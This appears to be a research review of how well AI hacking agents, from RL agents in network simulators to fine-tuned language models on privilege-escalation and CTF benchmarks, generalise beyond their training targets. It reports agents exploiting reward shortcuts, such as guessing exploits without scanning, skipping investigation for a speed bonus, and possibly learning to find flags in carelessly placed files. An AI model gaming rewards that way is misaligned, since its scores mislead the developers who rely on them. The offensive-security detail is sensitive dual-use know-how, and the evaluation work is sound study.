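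To isolate the effect of variety, Simon and colleagues trained some agents on four fixed networks, one of each size, and others on the constantly changing ones. Both groups used the same algorithm and a million training steps. The first group averaged 195 points on its four networks but scored far lower on 100 new ones. The second group averaged 167 points on its training networks and the same on new ones.

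The lower score of 167 does not necessarily mean that the second group was less skilled. An agent that has memorised four networks can skip the scans, while an agent on an unfamiliar network has to run them, which lowers its score. The absence of a gap is good evidence that these agents had not memorised individual networks. However, the same generator produced the training and test networks.

Memory made a large difference because each observation in this simulator contains only the result of the latest action, and an agent without a record of earlier scans can't connect what it has found. Simon and colleagues tested PPO with four kinds of memory. The simplest, a running table of everything the agent had discovered, added to each new observation, worked best. The agent with this table learned in about 1 million steps, compared with 2 million for one with a transformer, the type of neural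 network behind most language models, and 4 million for one with an LSTM, an older network designed for sequences. Simon and colleagues report that Terranova and colleagues had also added past discoveries to an agent's observations in 2024.

The agents' behaviour shows why a good score on new networks can be misleading. The agent with the transformer hardly scanned. It tried every exploit on a machine until one worked, then did the same with privilege-escalation attacks. It finished in about as many actions as the best agent, though with a lower reward. This strategy works on any network from the generator because each machine has only four possible exploits and four possible privilege-escalation attacks. With a realistic set of hundreds or thousands, it would be far too slow, and a defender would easily notice it.

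Agents also learned a quirk specific to their simulator, despite training on an endless supply of new networks. All but the LSTM agent did best on networks with seven machines. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the generator always putting the seventh machine in the same place, while an eighth creates an extra subnetwork.

Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, extended this work to networks of up to 40 machines with a simulator up to 80 times faster. They compared domain randomisation with two methods that choose training networks according to the agent's progress. Prioritized Level Replay returns to networks where the agent seems to have the most left to learn, and ACCEL also makes small changes to them. Both performed better than domain randomisation when the training networks had many connections between their subnetworks.

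Training on networks with fewer connections improved generalisation, even to test networks with more connections than any in training. In a sparsely connected network, the agent often can't reach some machines, so it has a smaller problem to solve. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues suggest that this mixture of easy and hard cases works as an unplanned curriculum.

But the simulator also blocks exploits that don't fit a machine's operating system and services. If it does this before the agent has scanned the machine, the agent can tell from the remaining options which exploits fit. It would not have this help on a real network.

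### Policies that work at any size

Changing the neural network can also help an agent cope with variety. A standard neural network has a separate input slot for each machine, so what it learns about the machine in slot 1 doesn't carry over to slot 5. In 2023, Janisch and colleagues built one that applies the same calculation to every machine, combines the results into an average and a maximum for the whole computer network, then uses this summary to score the actions available on each machine. It can handle any number of machines and has 4,684 parameters, compared with 77,294 in the standard neural network they tested.

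Janisch and colleagues trained both types of policy on networks with one or two subnetworks behind the entry point, then tested them on networks with a different layout and size. The two did about equally well in training, but the size-independent policy did better on the new networks, both when trained on small networks and tested on medium ones and the reverse. They call this initial evidence. They report the average reward over six runs, not the share of attacks that succeeded, so it is unclear how large the practical benefit is.

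According to Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, Terranova and colleagues took a similar approach in 2025. Their policies do not depend on the number or order of the machines, and their simulator, C-CyberBattleSim, bases its scenarios on real vulnerability databases and the output of scanning tools. More realistic scenarios help because a policy that works on any number of machines can still depend on an unrealistic description of each one.

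### From simulation to virtual machines

Janisch and colleagues built NASimEmu partly to test whether a policy learned in simulation works on real software. It pairs a simulator with an emulator. The emulator turns each of the agent's choices into a command for a standard penetration testing tool, runs the command on virtual machines, and translates the result back into the simulator's format.

In their one reported test, an agent trained only in simulation attacked a network of ten virtual machines, counting the router and the agent's own machine. It reached the sensitive data in 17 steps, a few of them pointless. Some attacks failed for no obvious reason, but the agent repeated them until they worked, because a failed action left its observation unchanged and the policy usually chose the same action again. The agent could therefore get stuck on a machine where the attack could never work,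 such as one with a security update.

This test is better evidence about the simulator than about generalisation because, according to the main text, the emulated network was a new example of a scenario type that the agent had trained on. Janisch and colleagues suggest that the agent abandoned one subnetwork because the corresponding subnetworks in training had never held anything valuable.

Vyas and colleagues describe an earlier test in CybORG, another environment with both a simulator and an emulator. Most of the DQN attack agents trained in the simulator still worked in the emulator. Vyas and colleagues think the others had probably overfitted to the simulator's observations, which came in discrete time steps, whereas the emulator ran in continuous time. Outside researchers could not easily check this because CybORG's developers never published the emulator and, according to Janisch and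 colleagues, stopped working on it.

### What the training networks have in common

Domain randomisation improves a policy's average reward over the networks in p(c). If all of those networks share a feature, the average doesn't penalise the policy for relying on it. In Janisch and colleagues' scenarios, for example, every machine with sensitive data ran the database program MySQL, in both training and testing. An agent that learned to look for MySQL could pass every test and then miss a company's most valuable files because they were on a machine without MySQL.

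The generators in both recent studies by Simon and his co-authors also guarantee a route to every sensitive machine the agent must capture. An agent trained on such networks never has to recognise that a network is secure and stop. Janisch and colleagues included networks with nothing to find, but their agents could not end an attack early.

Relying on features that all the training networks share isn't always harmful. On any network, an agent must be able to reach a machine before attacking it, so a policy that relies on this rule can still work outside the simulator. Relying on features that are constant in the simulator but vary elsewhere is harmful, and testing on networks from the same generator can't show which kind of feature a policy relies on.

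The evidence therefore suggests that training on varied networks widens the set of targets an agent can attack, sometimes greatly, but still leaves the agent limited to that set. The better results on more densely connected networks, and on layouts absent from training, show that the set can extend somewhat beyond the training examples. But in all these studies the agent chose from a list of actions that its developers had written, so it could not carry out an attack that wasn't on the list, however many networks it trained on. Language models, which some developers also train on automatically generated machines, do not have this particular limit because they can write their own commands.

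## Do fine-tuned language models carry their skill to new kinds of weakness?

PrivEsc-LLM, the Linux privilege-escalation agent introduced earlier, has had the most careful test of any fine-tuned agent so far. It did very well on new examples of the weaknesses it had trained on but usually failed on the one kind its developers had withheld from training. It is unclear whether narrow training caused the failure, because the underlying model may have learned too little about that weakness before fine-tuning.

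### New networks without new weaknesses

Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) tested Hackphyr, an earlier agent, on scenarios they called "previously unseen". They built it by fine-tuning Zephyr-7b-β, a freely available model with seven billion parameters, to play NetSecGame, the simulator from the renumbering experiment. The training data had about 1,640 questions with answers. Of these, 1,080 covered the rules and the current state of the game, and 450 gave practice in choosing a valid action and writing it in the right format. Only 113 showed good moves, taken from games that GPT-4 had played on a small network.

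The table gives each agent's win rate on that small network and on two others, with new addresses in every game.

| Agent | Small network | Full network | Three subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41.0% | 31.2% | 4.9% |
| Zephyr before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 23.7% | 1.8% |
| Hackphyr | 94.0% | 89.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 82.4% |

The full network was new to Hackphyr, but it differs little from the small one used in training. It has five staff computers instead of one, but the servers, layout and minimum number of steps are the same. The addresses are new, so Hackphyr can't have won by memorising them, but the tactics it learned on the small network need almost no change.

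The network with three subnetworks is a better test. The attacker has to take over one server to reach the next group of servers, so an attack takes at least eight steps instead of five. Hackphyr won half of its games there and the original Zephyr almost none, so the training clearly helped on a layout it did not include. Hackphyr's win rate was still 44 points lower than on the small network. Some of that drop occurred because the network is harder, since GPT-4, which was not trained on either network, lost 18 points. The 94% win rate on the small network also probably overstates Hackphyr's skill a little, because Rigaki and colleagues compared 16 combinations of training settings on that network and kept the one that won most often.

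Rigaki and colleagues added an automated defender that could end the game if the attacker repeated itself too often. Hackphyr's win rate on the small network fell from 94% to 60%, a larger drop than four extra computers had caused. GPT-4's win rate fell by 17 percentage points. Neither agent's prompt mentioned the defender.

Hackphyr's results only show how well it copes with new network layouts. Rigaki and colleagues conclude that it can succeed in "a completely different scenario", but all three networks share the simulator, the five types of action and the goal of sending stolen data to a machine on the internet. More than nine in ten of the training examples taught the simulator's rules and action format, which help on every network in NetSecGame but not outside it. The simulator also has a single action for breaking into a service, and valid actions always worked in these experiments,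 so none of the networks could contain a new kind of weakness.

### How PrivEsc-LLM's developers kept the test separate

PrivEsc-LLM types ordinary Linux commands, so its developers could test it on a weakness that calls for a different attack. Normann, Happe and colleagues first described the agent in March 2026 in *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*. They later changed its training and retitled the paper *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. In each round, the model writes one response, which can include several commands or password attempts.

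The training systems come from ten generators, one for each vulnerability family, such as passwords left in files or insecure scheduled jobs. Each generator randomises the usernames, passwords and file locations in every system, so the agent gains little by memorising them.

The final test uses 12 fixed scenarios from Happe's (2023) public benchmark. Normann and colleagues removed the benchmark's passwords, file names and job names from the generators. For one family, in which the user may run a particular program with full privileges, they also removed the program that the benchmark uses.

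These exclusions make some scenarios a harder test of transfer than others. Some scenarios, such as the scheduled jobs, differ from a training system only in names and locations, so they are close to renamed copies of it. The harder ones also use a different program, so the agent has to abuse one it never practised on, which is closer to a new instance of the family.

Ten of the 12 scenarios belong to families used in training. Another, in which the user can run anything with full privileges, has no close equivalent in training. The last involves Docker, a program that runs software in isolated compartments called containers. Normann and colleagues withheld this family completely, and no training system gave the user permission to run Docker.

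The researchers chose between versions of the agent by testing them on held-out systems, which came from the same ten generators as the training systems but used different random seeds. This kept the benchmark out of every decision about the model, but it also meant that they selected the agent only for its skill at familiar families. They would have rejected a version that was slightly worse at those families and much better at unfamiliar ones.

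The separation covers only the training that Normann and colleagues did. Happe had published the benchmark and recordings of earlier agents' attempts in 2023, well before the release of Qwen3, the model behind PrivEsc-LLM, so Qwen3's original training data may include them. That could inflate all the scores, but it is less likely to explain the improvement between training stages, since every stage started from the same model.

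### Demonstrations from a teacher that doesn't know the answer

In the supervised stage, the small model learned from 2,000 records of a larger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacking training systems. Normann and colleagues compared six kinds of record, which differed in whether the larger model knew the solution in advance and whether the record contained its full reasoning, a short version or none. They trained a copy of Qwen3 4B on each kind and ran each copy 500 times on held-out systems, with a limit of 20 rounds.

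| Reasoning in the records | Teacher knew the solution | Teacher did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The best student model learned from the records of a teacher model that had to find the weakness itself. Normann and colleagues think these records were more useful because they showed how to explore an unfamiliar system and recover from mistakes, which a teacher given the answer has little need to do.

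However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the solution. The teacher's extended thinking mode was on when it worked without the solution and off when it had the solution. With full reasoning, the records made without the solution were also about two and a half times as long. With short reasoning, students did slightly better when their teacher had the solution. The results support using the 73.2% recipe, but they are weaker evidence that hiding the solution made it work.

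### Overfitting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning then improved the agent on held-out systems for a few hundred steps, after which its success there began to fall. Normann and colleagues tried four reward designs, all of which are versions of

R = S + B + 0.1T − 0.05P.

S is the reward for gaining full control, and B is a bonus for doing so in few rounds. T is a bonus between 0 and 1 for using little time. P is 1 if the agent ever issues a tool call that the harness can't execute, and 0 otherwise. Every design includes S and the penalty based on P, but some also include B, T or both. A success always earns more than a failure.

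All four designs started from the same supervised model, which solved 76% of held-out runs within 20 rounds. Normann and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, and every 100 steps they tested a saved copy of the agent on 100 held-out runs.

| Bonuses in the reward | Best held-out success | Success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% at step 200 | 83% |
| Few rounds | 90% at step 400 | 75% |
| Little time | 90% at step 300 | 87% |
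| Both | 87% at step 200 | 79% |

A developer who watched only the success rate on the training systems would have had no reason to stop training, because it stayed high. The held-out systems came from the same ten generators as the training systems, so the agents were getting worse at new examples of weaknesses they were still practising. With the bonus for using few rounds, the agent performed about as well after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning as it had at the start.

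The March version of the paper gives a formula for its speed bonus that shows why such a reward might backfire. A successful attack earned

1 − τ/τ_max,

where τ is the number of rounds the attack took and τ_max is the limit. With a limit of 12 rounds, success in round 3 earns 0.75 and success in round 9 earns 0.25, which encourages the agent to skip the investigation. Because the agent can send several commands in one round, it can also try a whole set of familiar attacks for the price of a single round.

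Both designs with a bonus for using few rounds produced agents that often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before seeing any evidence for them. Normann and colleagues suggest that this shortcut transfers poorly because an agent on an unseen system has to act on what it finds. The transformer agent in Simon and colleagues' simulator also guessed, but guessing worked there because the list of exploits was short.

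Some of the decline may be chance. The best figure for each design is the highest of ten noisy readings, so the last reading would usually be lower even if nothing had changed. A fall from 90% to 87% over 100 runs could easily be chance, but a fall from 90% to 75% is harder to dismiss. The bonus for few rounds also lowered success at step 1,000 by the same 8 points whether it was added to the plain reward or to the reward with the time bonus.

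The explanation for the decline is less certain than the decline itself. Normann and colleagues report one set of results for each design, and another training run might have produced different ones. They also kept the formula's weights fixed, so the time bonus may have done less harm only because it was small.

The final PrivEsc-LLM is the agent with the time bonus at step 300. That stopping point was chosen using held-out tests, but the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was chosen using success on the training systems at step 200. Although that measure later failed to reveal the overfitting, step 200 was early in training, before most of the decline, so the choice probably did little harm.

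### What the 93.3% is made of

Normann and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of the final benchmark's 12 scenarios. The base model, Qwen3 4B, gained full control within 20 rounds in 40.8% of its runs. Supervised training raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning to 93.3%.

The base model was a reasonably strong starting point. Probst and colleagues cite earlier work in which small open models solved only 8% to 16% of standardised privilege-escalation tasks. A somewhat larger model would not have replaced the training, since Qwen3 14B reached only 51.7%.

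Letting a model write its own commands has a clear advantage over using ChainReactor, a planning program that finds attacks on Unix systems. ChainReactor produced a plan for one of the 12 scenarios, partly because it can only combine facts and actions that its developers have described.

PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 112 of 120 runs (93.3%). It succeeded in all 100 runs on scenarios from families in its training, and in all ten runs on the scenario with unrestricted privileges, which the base model could already solve. All eight failures were on the Docker scenario, which belongs to the withheld family and which the agent solved in two of ten runs. The same agent would have scored lower on a benchmark with a larger share of unfamiliar weaknesses.

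Supervised training alone left more room for improvement on familiar weaknesses. The agent succeeded in five of ten runs when it had to guess a weak password and in four of ten on a scheduled job that requires several steps. It usually failed because it ran out of rounds before trying enough passwords or finishing the attack. Reinforcement learning raised both scenarios to ten out of ten and made the agent fast. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded within five rounds in 78.3% of its runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable general model that succeeded in every run within 20 rounds.

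Other tests suggest that a perfect score on familiar families slightly overstates the agent's skill. On the held-out systems, the same version of the agent succeeded in 90% of runs within 20 rounds and 92% within 60. It succeeded in every run in only seven of the ten families. These systems vary much more than the ten fixed scenarios, so 90% is probably a better estimate of how well the agent handles a new example of a familiar weakness.

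A later rerun of the benchmark supports the same conclusion. Normann and colleagues ran PrivEsc-LLM 240 more times with each of three prompts, and its success rate ranged from 88.3% to 91.7%. The lowest rate corresponds to 28 failures. If they divided the runs evenly among the scenarios, only 20 were on the Docker scenario, so at least eight failures came from other scenarios.

The rerun also gives some evidence that fine-tuning with a single prompt made the agent less dependent on the prompt's wording, although it could have had the opposite effect. When Normann and colleagues replaced the detailed prompt with a minimal one, the base model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while PrivEsc-LLM's fell by less than two percentage points.

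### Why the agent failed on the withheld family

A user with permission to run Docker may be able to take over the whole system. PrivEsc-LLM identified this permission in every failed run. It usually gained full control inside a new container but couldn't extend that control to the host system. It then launched more containers and tried passwords until its rounds ran out. Even with 60 rounds, it succeeded only three times in ten.

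Probst and colleagues found that local models struggle mainly to discover vulnerabilities rather than to exploit them. PrivEsc-LLM's failure on the Docker scenario was therefore unusual for a small model. It had learned where to look and found the weakness, but it couldn't complete an attack it hadn't been trained on.

Normann and colleagues summarise their results as "Transfer holds within families, not across", but add that transfer across families remains an open question. Their caution is justified, because the claim that skills don't transfer across families depends on ten runs of one scenario.

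The failure could have come from a lack of knowledge. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model, solved the Docker scenario in all ten attempts without this training, even though its overall score of 80.8% was lower than PrivEsc-LLM's. Claude Opus 4.7 also solved it every time, so the scenario is not especially hard for a model that knows enough about Docker. Normann and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 4B doesn't, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already has. On this view, the training did no damage but had little relevant behaviour to strengthen.

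Another possible explanation is lock-in, where the agent abandons a promising attack too early and returns to what worked in training. No training system allowed the user to run Docker, so the agent never earned a reward for pursuing that route, while guessing passwords often earned one. The password attempts in the failed runs fit this explanation, but a model that had run out of ideas might try passwords too.

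The base model's score on the Docker scenario helps decide between these explanations. If Qwen3 4B succeeded there more often before training than after, the training took away a skill the model had. If it never succeeded, missing knowledge becomes more likely. Normann and colleagues give this score only in a chart of results by scenario, and when they discuss the failure, they compare PrivEsc-LLM with larger models instead. They report that the agent succeeded in none of its ten Docker runs after supervised training and in two after reinforcement learning, so there is no sign that the second stage made the agent worse at this scenario.

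A low score for the base model would show that it couldn't do the attack unaided, but not whether it could learn to. To find out, someone would need to add a Docker generator to the training and test the agent again, much like the same-target check described earlier. If a four-billion-parameter model then solved the scenario reliably, the original failure would be due to what the training had left out rather than the model's size.

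The March version of the agent gives another reason for doubt. On the same 12 scenarios, it succeeded within 20 rounds in 115 of 120 runs (95.8%). The other 11 scenarios account for at most 110 of those successes, so the agent must have solved the Docker scenario in at least five of its ten runs, even though Normann and colleagues had withheld Docker from its training as well. Both versions began as Qwen3 4B, but the March agent was trained on half as many demonstrations, which came from a different teacher with access to the solutions. Its reward also included a bonus for investigating the system before attacking.

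The difference between five successes in ten and two in ten could easily be chance, or it could mean that training details affect how well an agent handles an unfamiliar weakness. Either way, the March result is hard to reconcile with a firm rule that skill doesn't transfer from one family of weaknesses to another.

In the one failed run of the March agent that the paper describes, the agent saw that it had permission to use Docker, dismissed this as not immediately useful, and guessed passwords for the rest of its 60 rounds. Its prompt had listed Docker among the places to look for a weakness. This failure looks more like a habit from training than the later agent's unfinished attack does, though a single run can't show how common this behavior was.

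## Does training on one set of challenges raise scores on another?

The PrivEsc-LLM tests varied the weakness but kept the same task. Other developers have also varied the task, by training language models on one collection of CTF challenges and testing them on another. In the two broadest studies, the main models' scores rose on every outside benchmark, by 3 to 23 percentage points. It is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from better attacking rather than familiarity with the CTF format and the harness.

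### Three benchmarks with much in common

Both studies use the same three public benchmarks. InterCode-CTF takes its challenges from picoCTF, an online platform for high school students. NYU CTF Bench uses university-level challenges from the CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023. Cybench draws on four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The table covers only the challenges the researchers could get to run. The last column gives the mix of challenges in CTF-Dojo, one of the training sets.

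| Category | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | CTF-Dojo training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (breaking weak encryption) | 16 | 51 | 16 | 141 |
| Reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) | 27 | 51 | 6 | 52 |
| Binary exploitation (making a compiled program misbehave) | 2 | 38 | 2 | 20 |
| Forensics (recovering information from files) | 13 | 14 | 4 | 17 |
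| Web | 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Miscellaneous | 31 | 24 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 91 | 192 | 40 | 274 |

The collections differ in difficulty and in their mix of puzzles, but they all use the same six categories and a flag as proof of success, and contestants often publish write-ups of their solutions. Moving from one collection to another is therefore a smaller change than moving from any of them to a company's network.

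### Real attempts and invented ones

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on records of successful attempts at solving challenges. They took 658 challenges from pwn.college, an educational archive at Arizona State University, and had a language model write the files that set each one up in a container. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then tried to solve the challenges. Keeping at most two successes per challenge left 486 records from 274 challenges.

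The researchers found published write-ups for 150 of the 658 challenges and removed the flags so that they could give the write-ups to the larger models as hints. They deleted the hints from the finished records, and two researchers read a fifth of the records to check that no trace of the hints remained. They also removed three challenges that appear in the benchmarks, to keep the test separate from the training.

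The same team had already tried training without any working challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and another played the computer, inventing the output of each command. Only the copy playing the computer saw the write-up and the flag, and it could give a hint when the contestant got stuck. This produced 9,464 training records.

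Cyber-Zero separated training and test data more strictly than CTF-Dojo. It excluded every competition that the benchmarks cover, whereas CTF-Dojo removed individual challenges, which can leave others from the same event in the training data. As with PrivEsc-LLM, Qwen3's earlier training data may have included solutions to the test challenges. This would affect the scores themselves more than the gains, unless the new training makes memorised solutions easier to recall.

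| Model and training | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no CTF training | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, CTF-Dojo | 53.8% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Cyber-Zero | 64.8% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, no CTF training | 60.4% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, CTF-Dojo | 71.4% | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, Cyber-Zero | 73.6% | 9.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, no CTF training | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
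| Qwen3 32B, CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

The benchmarks rank differently depending on how the gains are measured, so the size of a gain is not a reliable sign of how close a benchmark is to the training data. After training on CTF-Dojo, the largest model solved 16 more challenges on InterCode-CTF, 11 more on NYU CTF Bench and 5 more on Cybench. InterCode-CTF has the largest gain in percentage points, but Cybench has the largest relative gain, from two challenges to seven. As a share of the challenges the model failed before training, the gains are 52% on InterCode-CTF, 6% on NYU CTF Bench and 13% on Cybench.

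Differences in difficulty explain this pattern at least as well as distance from the training challenges does. Half of the challenges behind the CTF-Dojo records are cryptography, and Cybench has the largest share of cryptography among the three benchmarks. If distance mattered most, scores should have risen more on Cybench than on InterCode-CTF, where fewer than a fifth of the challenges are cryptography.

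The CTF-Dojo gains may also be slightly too large. Cyber-Zero ran each model once per challenge. CTF-Dojo describes three runs per challenge, yet its scores for the untrained models are identical to Cyber-Zero's. Every score for the trained models also corresponds to a whole number of challenges, which would be unlikely if the scores were averages over three runs. If a challenge counted as solved when any of the three runs succeeded, the trained models had more chances than the untrained ones.

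Zhuo and colleagues also changed the ports, file paths and other details of the CTF-Dojo challenges between attempts, and they say this prevents overfitting. Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges in four attempts with the changes and 169 without them. But they had not trained Qwen3-Coder on these challenges, so the comparison can't show that the changes prevent overfitting to them. The score more likely rose because a fresh set-up sometimes works where an earlier one was broken, which they also mention. To test their claim, they would need to train one model on records from varied challenges and another on records from fixed ones.

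### Cryptography challenges from a generator

The gain is much larger when the test is much closer to the training data. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) built Random-Crypto, a program that generates challenges from 50 families of ciphers and cryptographic flaws. It picks a family, randomises details such as the key, and encrypts a random flag. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that could write and run Python code, on 1,700 easy challenges.

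Their main result is a rise in Pass@8 from 0.35 to 0.88. Pass@8 is the share of challenges that an agent solves at least once in eight tries, which is a generous measure. An agent with a one in four chance on every try would score

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90.

The 0.88 score comes from the easy part of Random-Crypto's own test set. The researchers had checked the test challenges by hand, but the same generator produced both the test and training challenges, so the test contained new instances of known families. The published fractions are consistent with 17 easy challenges, which would mean the agent went from solving 6 to solving 15. This improvement also required hints during at least part of the training. The agent trained without hints reached only 0.41, or 7 of 17.

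The outside test had eight cryptography challenges from picoCTF. Pass@8 rose from 0.25 to 0.38, so the agent solved three challenges instead of two. Muzsai and colleagues take this as a sign of real skill but admit the set is too small for a firm conclusion.

A revised version of the Random-Crypto paper has a larger outside test and a clearer example of an agent improving mostly on the kind of challenge it trained on. On the Random-Crypto test set, the agents trained with and without hints now did about equally well, with a Pass@8 of 0.90 and 0.88, up from 0.10. On 120 picoCTF challenges, the agent trained with hints reached 0.18, a gain of 0.11 according to the results table and 0.08 according to the text. The agent trained without hints reached 0.08, a gain of 0.01, compared with 0.78 on the generated challenges. This small gain is partly because 95 of the 120 picoCTF challenges came with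 files the agent couldn't process efficiently, but that problem affected both agents.

### When the test machines may be in the training data

xOffense is a penetration testing system in which several agents share the work of scanning and attacking a machine. Phung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xOffense*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for it on question-and-answer pairs, many of which they derived from write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines on three platforms: TryHackMe, HackTheBox and VulnHub.

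One of Phung and colleagues' two tests, AI-Pentest-Benchmark, consists entirely of VulnHub machines. They used six of these machines and describe no step that removed material about them from the training data. The fine-tuned model completed many more of the steps needed to take over the machines than the original model did. Its best completion rate over five runs was 63 percentage points higher on WestWild and 55 points higher on Victim1. The gains may come from general skills learned in fine-tuning, or the training data may have included solutions to these machines. Searching that data for the six machines' names would be a simple first check.

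The other test, AutoPenBench, has less obvious overlap with the training data. The original Qwen3-32B solved 10 of its 33 tasks, and the fine-tuned model solved 24. The count rose from 7 to 18 on the 22 teaching exercises and from 3 to 6 on the 11 tasks with real, published vulnerabilities. Several of those vulnerabilities are famous, including Log4Shell and Heartbleed, so the training data may well include instructions for exploiting them even if it contains nothing from the benchmark.

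Phung and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts and tools may contain shortcuts suited to particular tasks, so the improvement may partly reflect "dataset artifacts rather than genuine reasoning ability". They also warn that the training data over-represents some kinds of weakness, which may bias the model towards certain attacks. They don't discuss the possible overlap with VulnHub.

### Familiarity with the format

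Even when the training and test challenges don't overlap, a model can score higher by learning how to take the test. The CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero models were tested in EnIGMA+, a harness for CTF agents. The CTF-Dojo training records were also collected in EnIGMA+, and the Cyber-Zero records were written in the format of its predecessor, EnIGMA. The models therefore practised issuing commands in almost exactly the form the test required.

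In the Cyber-Zero study, most of one model's apparent gain seems to be recovery of an ability that earlier training had damaged. The model was the larger of the two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to fix software bugs. Its score on InterCode-CTF rose from 34.1% to 71.4% after Cyber-Zero training, a gain of 37 points. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size, without the bug-fixing training, rose from 68.1% to the same 71.4%. The 34-point difference between the two starting scores is the part of the gain that looks like recovery.

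The smaller SWE-agent-LM scored 0% before Cyber-Zero training. Zhuo and colleagues inspected its attempts, found that it failed to follow basic instructions, and suspected severe overfitting to software engineering. Cyber-Zero training raised its score to 46.2%, close to the 47.3% that the corresponding Qwen2.5 model reached with the same training.

Random-Crypto's revised paper has a similar puzzle. The researchers gave their agents 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, a format absent from the training. Pass@8 for the best agent rose from 0.04 to 0.19, which they interpret as a sign of flexible problem-solving. Each question offered between four and eight answers. If only one was right, guessing at random among eight options would give

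1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.66.

A score so far below chance suggests that the agents seldom gave an answer in an accepted format, or kept repeating the same wrong one, so the improvement may have little to do with cryptography.

Other results are harder to attribute to format alone. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its 60.4% with no CTF training. With all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. A tenth of the data should still contain hundreds of complete examples, probably enough to learn how the harness works, so the gain from adding the rest suggests that the model also learned something about the puzzles. However, more challenges also meant more training, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. A more direct test would be to train a comparison model on records from the same harness that have nothing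 to do with security. If its CTF score rose as much, the gain would come from the format.

The type of training still matters in newer models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a September report on training models for security work, compares two models that other developers had built from the same version of Qwen3.5. The original model solved 19.68% of NYU CTF Bench, while one derived model solved 23.40% and the other 4.79%. *Feyospace-v1* concludes that training aimed at coding doesn't reliably transfer to CTF challenges and that the outcome depends on whether the model learns the relevant security reasoning from the data. That explanation is plausible, but the weaker model might also have lost some of its ability to work within a harness, as SWE-agent-LM had.

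A model can learn bad habits if its training data is selected only by whether the agent got the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo accepts an attempt as training data because it ended with the right flag, without checking how the agent found it. An agent that found the flag in a carelessly placed file would pass this check, and a model trained on its record could learn to look for such files. The habit might raise scores on other CTF benchmarks but would be useless on a system with no flag. Cyber-Zero had some protection against this because it used a language model to compare each record with the original write-up.

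Researchers can use live competitions to test models on challenges with no published solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) ran agents in five of them after finding that an existing agent with web search exposed contamination and possible cheating on older benchmarks. A trained model that did well in such a competition could not have memorised the answers. But live challenges still have flags and mostly the same puzzle categories, so a good score would not show how much the model depends on the CTF format.

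## Can an agent be overfitted without changing the model?

A developer can fit an agent to its test targets without training the model, as in the earlier example of the thirty prompts. The same can happen when developers use benchmark scores to choose an agent's tools, how several agents share the work, or settings such as the number of rounds.

Part of the fitting is deliberate. A developer reads a failed attempt, sees that the agent never looked in a certain place, and adds an instruction to look there. This permanently raises the score on that challenge, but the instruction helps elsewhere only if other systems share the pattern. The rest comes from chance and happens even when none of the changes is useful.

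### The best of twenty harnesses

Suppose a benchmark has 40 independent tasks, and a harness would solve half of all such tasks in the long run. Its score on these 40 has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

or 7.9 points, so a score of 42% or 58% would be unremarkable.

Now suppose a developer builds 20 harnesses that are all exactly this good and scores each one independently. On average, the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best harness should therefore score about

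50 + 1.87 × 7.9 ≈ 65%.

The best of the 20 harnesses scores 65% on the 40 tasks, which is 15 points, or six tasks, above its true success rate. On fresh tasks it should fall back to 50%. The drop looks like a 15-point generalisation gap, although this harness is no better suited to the old tasks than the other 19.

The table gives the expected excess, in points, for other numbers of harnesses and tasks.

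| Equally good harnesses tried | 40 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

In practice, harnesses differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer usually brings some real improvement too. If the true success rates of the 20 harnesses had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner on 40 tasks would score about 17 points above the average harness. On fresh tasks, its lead would shrink to about 5 points, so the benchmark would overstate the improvement from tuning by about 12 points.

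The calculation assumes independent scores, but developers normally run every harness on the same tasks. Some of those tasks are so easy or so hard that nearly every harness gets the same result, which makes the scores vary less and shrinks the excess. Rerunning the winning harness on the same tasks removes the luck of a single run, but only fresh tasks can show how much of its advantage comes from happening to suit those particular tasks.

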